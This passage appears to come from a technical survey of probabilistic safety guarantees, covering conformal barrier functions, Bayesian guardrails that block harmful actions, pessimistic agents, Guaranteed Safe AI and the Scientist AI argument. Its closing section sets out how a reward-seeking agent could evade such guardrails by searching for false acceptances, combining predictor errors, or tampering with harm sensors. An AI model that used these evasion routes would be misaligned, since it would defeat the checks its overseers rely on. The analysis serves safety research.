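The controller was faster than the planner that used prediction sets because it ignored prediction errors about people who were far away. Even its collision-free runs came well within two metres of someone, which is permitted when the target applies only to the average. The table covers only one scene, and the settings that worked there may not work in another.

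### Belief control barrier functions

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) uses conformal prediction to keep a robot safe when it is unsure of its position. As in the planners of the previous section, the robot represents its belief with particles. A barrier function h is positive wherever the robot is safe. To keep h positive, the robot must limit how fast h falls as it approaches zero.

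Between two measurements, the program records each particle's lowest value of h so far and ranks the particles by that value. For a permitted risk δ and N particles, it selects the safest (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. It then changes the proposed movement as little as possible while satisfying the barrier condition for all the selected particles. With 8,000 particles and δ = 0.01, it must satisfy the condition for 7,921 and may ignore the other 79. If the true state is exchangeable with the particles, the robot stays safe until the next measurement with probability at least 0.99, by the rank argument.

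Vahs and colleagues show that the probability of staying safe over M intervals is at least (1 − δ)ᴹ. With δ = 0.01 and five measurements per second, the bound for ten seconds is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The union bound is weaker, at 0.5, but does not need their proof's assumption that past safety does not raise the risk in the next interval. Under their bound, 99% safety over the ten seconds requires δ = 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.0002, and at least 4,975 particles. An hour would require about 1.8 million particles. The paper misprints the formula for δ as 1 − δₐ^(1/M), where δₐ is the total permitted risk. With δₐ = 0.01, that version would guarantee only a 1% probability of safety.

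The experiments consist of 100 simulated runs of each of two tasks. In the first, the robot gets its best position readings right beside the unsafe area. In the second, it measures only its distance from an antenna. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal and stays safe throughout.

| Controller | First task: safe | First task: success | Antenna: safe | Antenna: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
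| Tree search (CPFT-DPW, short time step) | 79% | 56% | 99% | 0% |
| Gathers information, no safety filter | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Safety filter, no information gathering | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
| Both | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The filter prevents most unsafe movements, but the robot also has to gather information or it gets stuck. The tree-search planner limits expected cost instead of the probability of harm, so it solves a somewhat different problem.

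In a third task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. This task required an allowed risk of 0.1 per interval because the robot would otherwise not move. Over 50 intervals, that guarantees only a 0.005 probability of staying safe, yet the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings. The filter also ran in real time with 8,000 particles on a floating robot, which reached its goal in the reported runs.

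Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this method depends on accurate inference, because its calibration scores come from the particles rather than from past cases in which someone observed the true state. The proof assumes that the particles are independent draws from the exact belief. This holds only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and the paper's resampling method does not draw them independently. If the robot is in a place where it has no particles, the scores do not reflect this. The guarantee also requires that a movement satisfying all the barrier conditions always exists, and that a new measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe.

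## Blocking risky actions when the model of the world is uncertain

Inference guarantees cover only the error in computing the model's probabilities, so if the model is wrong, even perfect inference doesn't bound the real risk of an action. For example, a robot whose particles match its exact belief can still hit a wall that is missing from its map.

More data does not always correct a wrong model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that considers only two theories of a fair coin, both wrong. Suppose one theory gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 8, which gives odds of 43 million to one in favour of one of the theories. As the tosses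 continue, the leading theory changes infinitely often. If heads stands for a valve failure, exact inference will at times assign near certainty to the theory that the risk is 0.1, when it is really 0.5.

With other sets of theories, the posterior converges to the theory that best fits all the observations, which may be wrong about harm. Suppose that each day a machine fails with probability 0.01 and an unrelated event occurs with probability 0.5, and an agent observes both. One theory is right about the event but assigns failure a probability of 0.001. Another is right about failure but assigns the event a probability of 0.6. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.014 per day for the first theory and 0.020 for the second, so the first theory's weight approaches 1 as data accumulate, even though it understates the risk of failure by a factor of ten.

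### Judging an action by the most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that considers every theory with enough posterior weight and blocks an action if any of these theories assigns it an unacceptably high probability of harm. If one of these theories is correct, the highest of their estimates is never below the correct theory's estimate, though their average may be.

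The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and adds up the weights, starting with the largest. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the running total, where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. The table shows an example with four theories.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight divided by running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.001 |
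| B | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B and estimates the risk at 0.01. With α = 0.02, it also keeps C, and the estimate rises to 0.3. With α = 0.005, it keeps all four, and the estimate is 0.9. The posterior average is 0.024, so a high cut-off can make this "pessimistic" estimate lower than the average.

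### Why the true theory stays in the set

The proof follows the true theory's posterior weight, w, as observations arrive. Let wⱼ be the weight of theory j and fⱼ(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, with f*(z) for the true theory. By Bayes' rule, the observation changes w to w f*(z) / Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ(z). The expected value of 1/w after the observation is therefore

Σ over z of f*(z) × (Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ(z)) / (w f*(z)) = (1/w) × Σ over z of Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ(z) ≤ 1/w.

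The factor f*(z) cancels, leaving a sum of probabilities that cannot exceed 1. So 1/w never increases on average, which makes it a supermartingale. For example, suppose two theories start with equal weight, so 1/w is 2. The true theory gives an alarm a probability of 0.1, and the other gives it 0.9. With probability 0.1 an alarm sounds and 1/w rises to 10. Otherwise 1/w falls to about 1.11, so its average is still 2.

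Ville's inequality says that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches k times its starting value with probability at most 1/k. Otherwise, if it were a share price, a trader could make money on average by buying at the start and selling once the price had risen k-fold. Setting k = 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. The running total is at most 1, so if

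α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),

the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm probability among the theories it keeps is then an upper bound on the true one.

Earlier guarantees for long sequences needed a smaller failure allowance at each step. This guarantee covers every step and every action at once, because all the failures come from a single event, which is that the data are misleading. The δ therefore means something different from the δ in an (ε, δ) guarantee. Here it bounds the probability of misleading data, and an agent can't redraw its past data the way an algorithm can redraw its random bits.

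The bound on the weight is nearly tight. Suppose the true theory has prior weight 0.01 and gives the first observation a probability of 0.05, while a rival theory predicts that observation with certainty. Suppose also that the two theories agree about everything afterwards. Then, with probability 0.05, the weight of the true theory falls to about 0.0005, which is δ = 0.05 times its prior weight, and stays there.

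The guarantee requires the true theory to have positive prior weight. No cut-off helps if that weight is zero, as in the coin example. If it is positive but unknown, the designer has to assume a lower limit for it to choose the cut-off. A prior that halves the weight for each extra bit of description gives a 100-bit theory a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so at δ = 0.05 the cut-off must be below 4 × 10⁻³².

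Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed distribution. The true theory eventually has the largest weight. After that, any theory with a larger product of weight and harm probability than the true theory must also have a higher harm probability. A guardrail can therefore use the theory with the largest product without underestimating the probability of harm, but the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed to reach that point.

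Risk can accumulate across actions even if the bound for each one is correct. If the guardrail accepts actions with a harm probability of up to C, the chance of any harm over T steps is at most δ + TC. For 25 steps and δ = 0.05, keeping this bound to at most 0.1 requires a C of at most 0.002.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has ten random yes/no features, which the agent can see. A hidden list sets the value of each feature to 1 or 0. An arm's average reward is the total value of the features it has, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updates them after each reward.

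The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to the expected average reward of the best arm. High reward therefore coincides with harm, as when profit conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with several values of the permitted risk C and compared four guardrails.

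| Guardrail | Estimated harm of an arm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Harm under the true hidden list, which a real agent would not know | Almost no deaths at low C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | Average over all lists | No deaths at low C, but frequent deaths and generally less reward than with the true theory at higher C |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory | Highest harm among the lists above the cut-off α | Frequent deaths with α near 1, few deaths and little reward with α near 0 |
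| Largest product | Harm under the list with the largest product of weight and harm probability | About as cautious as a very low α |

With the true theory at C = 0.1, deaths occur because risk accumulates across actions. Twenty-five actions, each with a 0.1 probability of harm, would end in an explosion 93% of the time. At intermediate cut-offs, the pessimistic guardrail did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

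With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, the proof requires a cut-off below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Any cut-off above 1/1,024, or about 0.001, has no guarantee. But in the experiment, very low cut-offs rejected almost every action, because at the start the guardrail keeps all 1,024 lists, including the one that gives every feature a value of 1. Under that list, an arm with three or more features has at least a 0.13 probability of exceeding the threshold of about 4.1. At C = 0.1 the guardrail therefore accepts only arms with at most two features. In 57% of episodes there are no such arms, so the episode ends before the first step.

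An agent outside this test might be able to wait, but waiting would not help if the guardrail blocks every informative action. The posterior would never change, so the block would stay in place, as with the driver in the Thompson sampling example who never tries the shortcut.

When α was large, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of safe arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, which a guardrail needs to stop, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

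### Adding inference error

The proof assumes exact posterior weights. Bengio and colleagues leave the effect of approximation error as an open problem, but we can extend their argument to two simple kinds of error.

Suppose first that the approximate weights add up to 1 and that each is at least 1/c times the exact weight. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the approximate weight of the true theory never falls below δ/c times its prior weight, so dividing the cut-off by c preserves the bound. For example, if an approximate counter has ε = 0.8, dividing its estimates by their sum gives weights within a factor of 3.24 of the exact posterior weights. The cut-off for 1,024 theories then falls from 0.00005 to 0.000015. This lower cut-off makes the guardrail even more cautious, and the counter's failure probability has to be added to δ.

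Additive error is much harder to tolerate. If it is larger than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the approximate weight of that theory can be zero, so no positive cut-off would keep it. In the bandit, an additive error of only 0.00005 is too large. A sampler that draws independent theories from the posterior would need about 94,000 draws to have a 99% chance of including a theory whose weight is about that small. A variational approximation can leave the theory out while adding only 0.00005 to the KL divergence. An amortised network with a small average error may also miss it.

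The guardrail also needs an upper bound on the probability of harm under each theory. With 1,024 theories, 10 actions and 25 steps, there are up to 256,000 such probabilities. Estimating all of them to within 0.01 by simulation, with a total failure probability of 0.01, takes about 85,000 runs for each. The guardrail then adds 0.01 to the highest estimate before comparing it with C.

When there are too many theories to list, a program must search for one that has enough weight and assigns a high probability to harm. Evaluating each theory may require a sum over hidden variables, in which case the program must again maximise over sums. If the search stops early, it gives only a lower bound on the highest harm probability, which cannot show that an action is safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortised inference for this search, in which a trained network proposes theories, but this gives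 no guarantee about the theories the network misses.

### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build caution into the agent's own choice of actions, whereas a guardrail filters actions that something else proposes. Their agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total weight exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

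Such an agent explores very little, so it can let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. To decide when to defer, it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posteriors. It defers if the mentor's expected reward in this sample exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if that pessimistic value is zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

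The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any such event that a sufficiently simple program can recognise, and imagine a model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. If this model has prior weight w(E), the agent causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, with probability at most

(1 − β)/w(E).

Until E happens, the imagined model and the true one predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. The supermartingale argument then limits how far both weights can fall. While the imagined model is in the set, any policy that would cause E at the next step has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers. If w(E) is 0.00001, a 95% guarantee requires a β of at least 0.9999995.

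The designers do not need to define or even recognise the catastrophe. But the theorem also applies to good events without precedent, such as the first cure for a disease, so a very pessimistic agent will avoid causing those too. The theorem no longer protects against an event once it has happened, because the event refutes the imagined model. It also assumes that the mentor does not cause the catastrophe.

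The agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to take the reward of 1 more than half the time. Letting the mentor make every choice at first can also raise the weight of the true model before the agent takes over.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is in the agent's set of models. This assumption is mild if the set contains every computable model, but the calculation is then infeasible. The performance results also hold only in the limit and give no bound on performance at any finite time.

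### "Guaranteed safe AI" and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general framework for such guarantees. It has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how reliably the system meets the specification in that model. In the Bayesian guardrail, the set of theories is the world model, the limit on harm is the specification, and the comparison between them is the verifier.

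One ranking of verifiers runs from level 0 to level 10. Inference that converges only in the limit, such as MCMC, is at level 6. Methods with error bounds after finite time are at level 8, and sound upper bounds on the probability of failure are at level 9. In this ranking, only verifiers at level 8 or above count as strong.

They rank world models from a black-box simulator to a formally verified abstraction of the laws of physics. For a system that no one can predict accurately, such as a human driver, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety under every one. This avoids assigning probabilities to the behaviours, but a large set may leave no acceptable action, as with the exploding bandit.

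The strongest criticism concerns the world model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the framework moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather work out the threats directly. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the real world rarely fits a fully specified set of rules, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the position paper, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

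Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies. The first is that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a car that makes 36,000 decisions in an hour, this bound is 0.965 if ε = 10⁻⁶, but only 0.027 if ε = 10⁻⁴.

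The formula is useful only if there is evidence for such a small ε. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a million miles without a test driver intervening would suggest a failure rate below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would pass the test 37% of the time. They also warn that the result may no longer hold if other drivers start behaving differently around autonomous cars.

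Their second reply is that an AI system can carry out a complicated dangerous plan only if accurate world models are possible. But this does not show that the model a verifier needs is possible. A dangerous plan requires accurate predictions along one course of action, while a safety proof has to cover every course of action the system might take. An AI system's predictions may also be accurate even if no one can check them.

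The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a stated assumption. But stating an assumption does not make it true, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies to any claim about the real world.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that checks for signs of an inaccurate world model during operation and switches to a trusted backup if it finds them. For a moving car, the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe stop, since switching off the controller would be dangerous. The monitor could detect a road surface that does not match the model, but this helps only if the mismatch is detectable before the car loses its grip.

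### The Scientist AI argument

A neural network that estimates risk might also systematically underestimate it because training has given the network goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this possibility for a design that the research organisation LawZero calls Scientist AI. The design trains a predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. The training data distinguish facts from claims that someone made, so the predictor can estimate whether a claim is true instead of imitating the speaker. "Disinterested" means that training never rewards or selects a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

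A guardrail withholds the predictor's answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. The log-odds of harm are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. A predictor counts as dangerous if, according to the exact posterior, using it with this guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment by more than a second limit.

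The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

Pr[dangerous] ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share at any level of loss. If the share were at most one in a billion and training could increase it at most a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof multiplies the two limits at each level of loss and averages over the levels.

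No one can compute either number directly, so the argument depends on reasons to think both are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to approve 100 dangerous messages to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, of predictors would make them all. They present this figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the figure is so small only because it does. If 1% of predictors instead had a single flaw that made them underestimate every such risk, the share would be 0.01.

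Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest looking for dangerous predictors at each level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none would not prove it. Randomly initialised networks almost never have a low loss, so sampling them directly provides little information about the loss levels that matter after training.

The theorem does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, such as an inference error that treats a 0.1 chance that another car cuts in as 0.01. To handle approximation error, the paper proposes a safety margin below the limit, as in the overtaking example. This is valid, but the paper assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior and gives no convergence rate, so a user cannot calculate the margin.

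An additive margin also works poorly for a rule based on log-odds. If the posterior probability of harm is 0.001, an additive error of 0.0009 can lower the estimate to 0.0001, which reduces the log-odds by 2.3. But if both probabilities in the comparison are small and accurate to within a factor of 1.1, the difference in log-odds can be wrong by at most about 0.19. The guardrail therefore needs multiplicative accuracy for rare harms.

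The theorem implies safety in the real world only if two further assumptions hold. The first is that the set of models includes a correct one, as in the 2024 guardrail. The second is that the posterior average is an adequate measure of danger, since the theorem uses that average rather than the harm probability under the most pessimistic plausible theory. In the example with theories A to D, the average is 0.024 even if theory D is true and the actual probability of harm is 0.9.

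The second is that the guardrail would keep the total risk low if the predictor were exact. Limits on individual answers do not ensure this. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold, raising a risk of one in a million to about 2%. The paper also includes a simpler result that does not depend on a claim about rare predictors. If the predictor converges to the posterior and the exact guardrail is adequate, the risk according to the posterior is within the limit once training has converged.

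### Proposals that exploit errors in the risk estimate

An agent that seeks high reward may search for actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts. The errors in the risk estimate would then depend on who proposes the actions, which the discussion so far has not considered. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

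Suppose a neural network guardrail wrongly accepts one dangerous action in a million. If an agent proposes 1,000 dangerous actions without regard to the guardrail, the chance that any gets through is about 0.1%. If it can try ten million variants, about ten get through. This is the optimizer's curse again, but training can make the problem worse. If training reinforces accepted actions that earn high reward, the agent may learn to propose dangerous actions that the guardrail accepts. Tests on its earlier proposals would then no longer indicate how often the guardrail fails.

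The exact version of the 2024 guardrail does not have this weakness. As long as the guardrail keeps the true theory, its bound holds for every action at once, so an agent cannot get around it by choosing actions cleverly. The loopholes come from approximating the weights and harm probabilities, or from a set of theories that omits the true one.

Some approximations also make it harder for an agent to search for errors to exploit. If a counter or simulator draws fresh random bits after the agent has fixed its proposal, the agent cannot aim at a particular error. The shrinking failure allowances described earlier for repeated safety checks then limit the total probability of failure, however many proposals the agent makes. A bound that is valid whatever a neural network outputs, like the cost-shifting bounds for the most probable assignment, leaves no false acceptances to find. The problem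 remains unsolved for a network that estimates the risk directly, because it makes the same mistake every time and the agent can exploit it repeatedly.

The agent can also produce the coordination that the Scientist AI argument treats as rare, by finding and combining predictor mistakes that are unrelated and involve no intent to deceive. In the chatbot example, suppose the guardrail wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous messages, and each rewording has the same independent chance of acceptance. An agent that can keep rewording needs about 100 attempts per message, or a million for all 10,000. The theorem of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues doesn't cover adversarial queries or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

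An agent could also exploit the estimate by tampering with the records of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If the agent disables the sensor and then causes harm, no harm is recorded, which counts as evidence against the first theory. If the first theory gave such a record a probability of 0.01 and the second predicted it with certainty, three incidents would reduce the odds in favour of the first by a factor of a million, possibly below the cut-off.

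With a low enough cut-off, the guardrail probably still includes both theories before the first incident. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. Once an attempt succeeds, the data no longer come from the process the proof assumes, so the guarantee does not apply.

Limiting the number of rejected proposals would slow an agent's search for loopholes, but an agent that can predict which actions the guardrail will block could still search privately and submit only the action it expects to pass.
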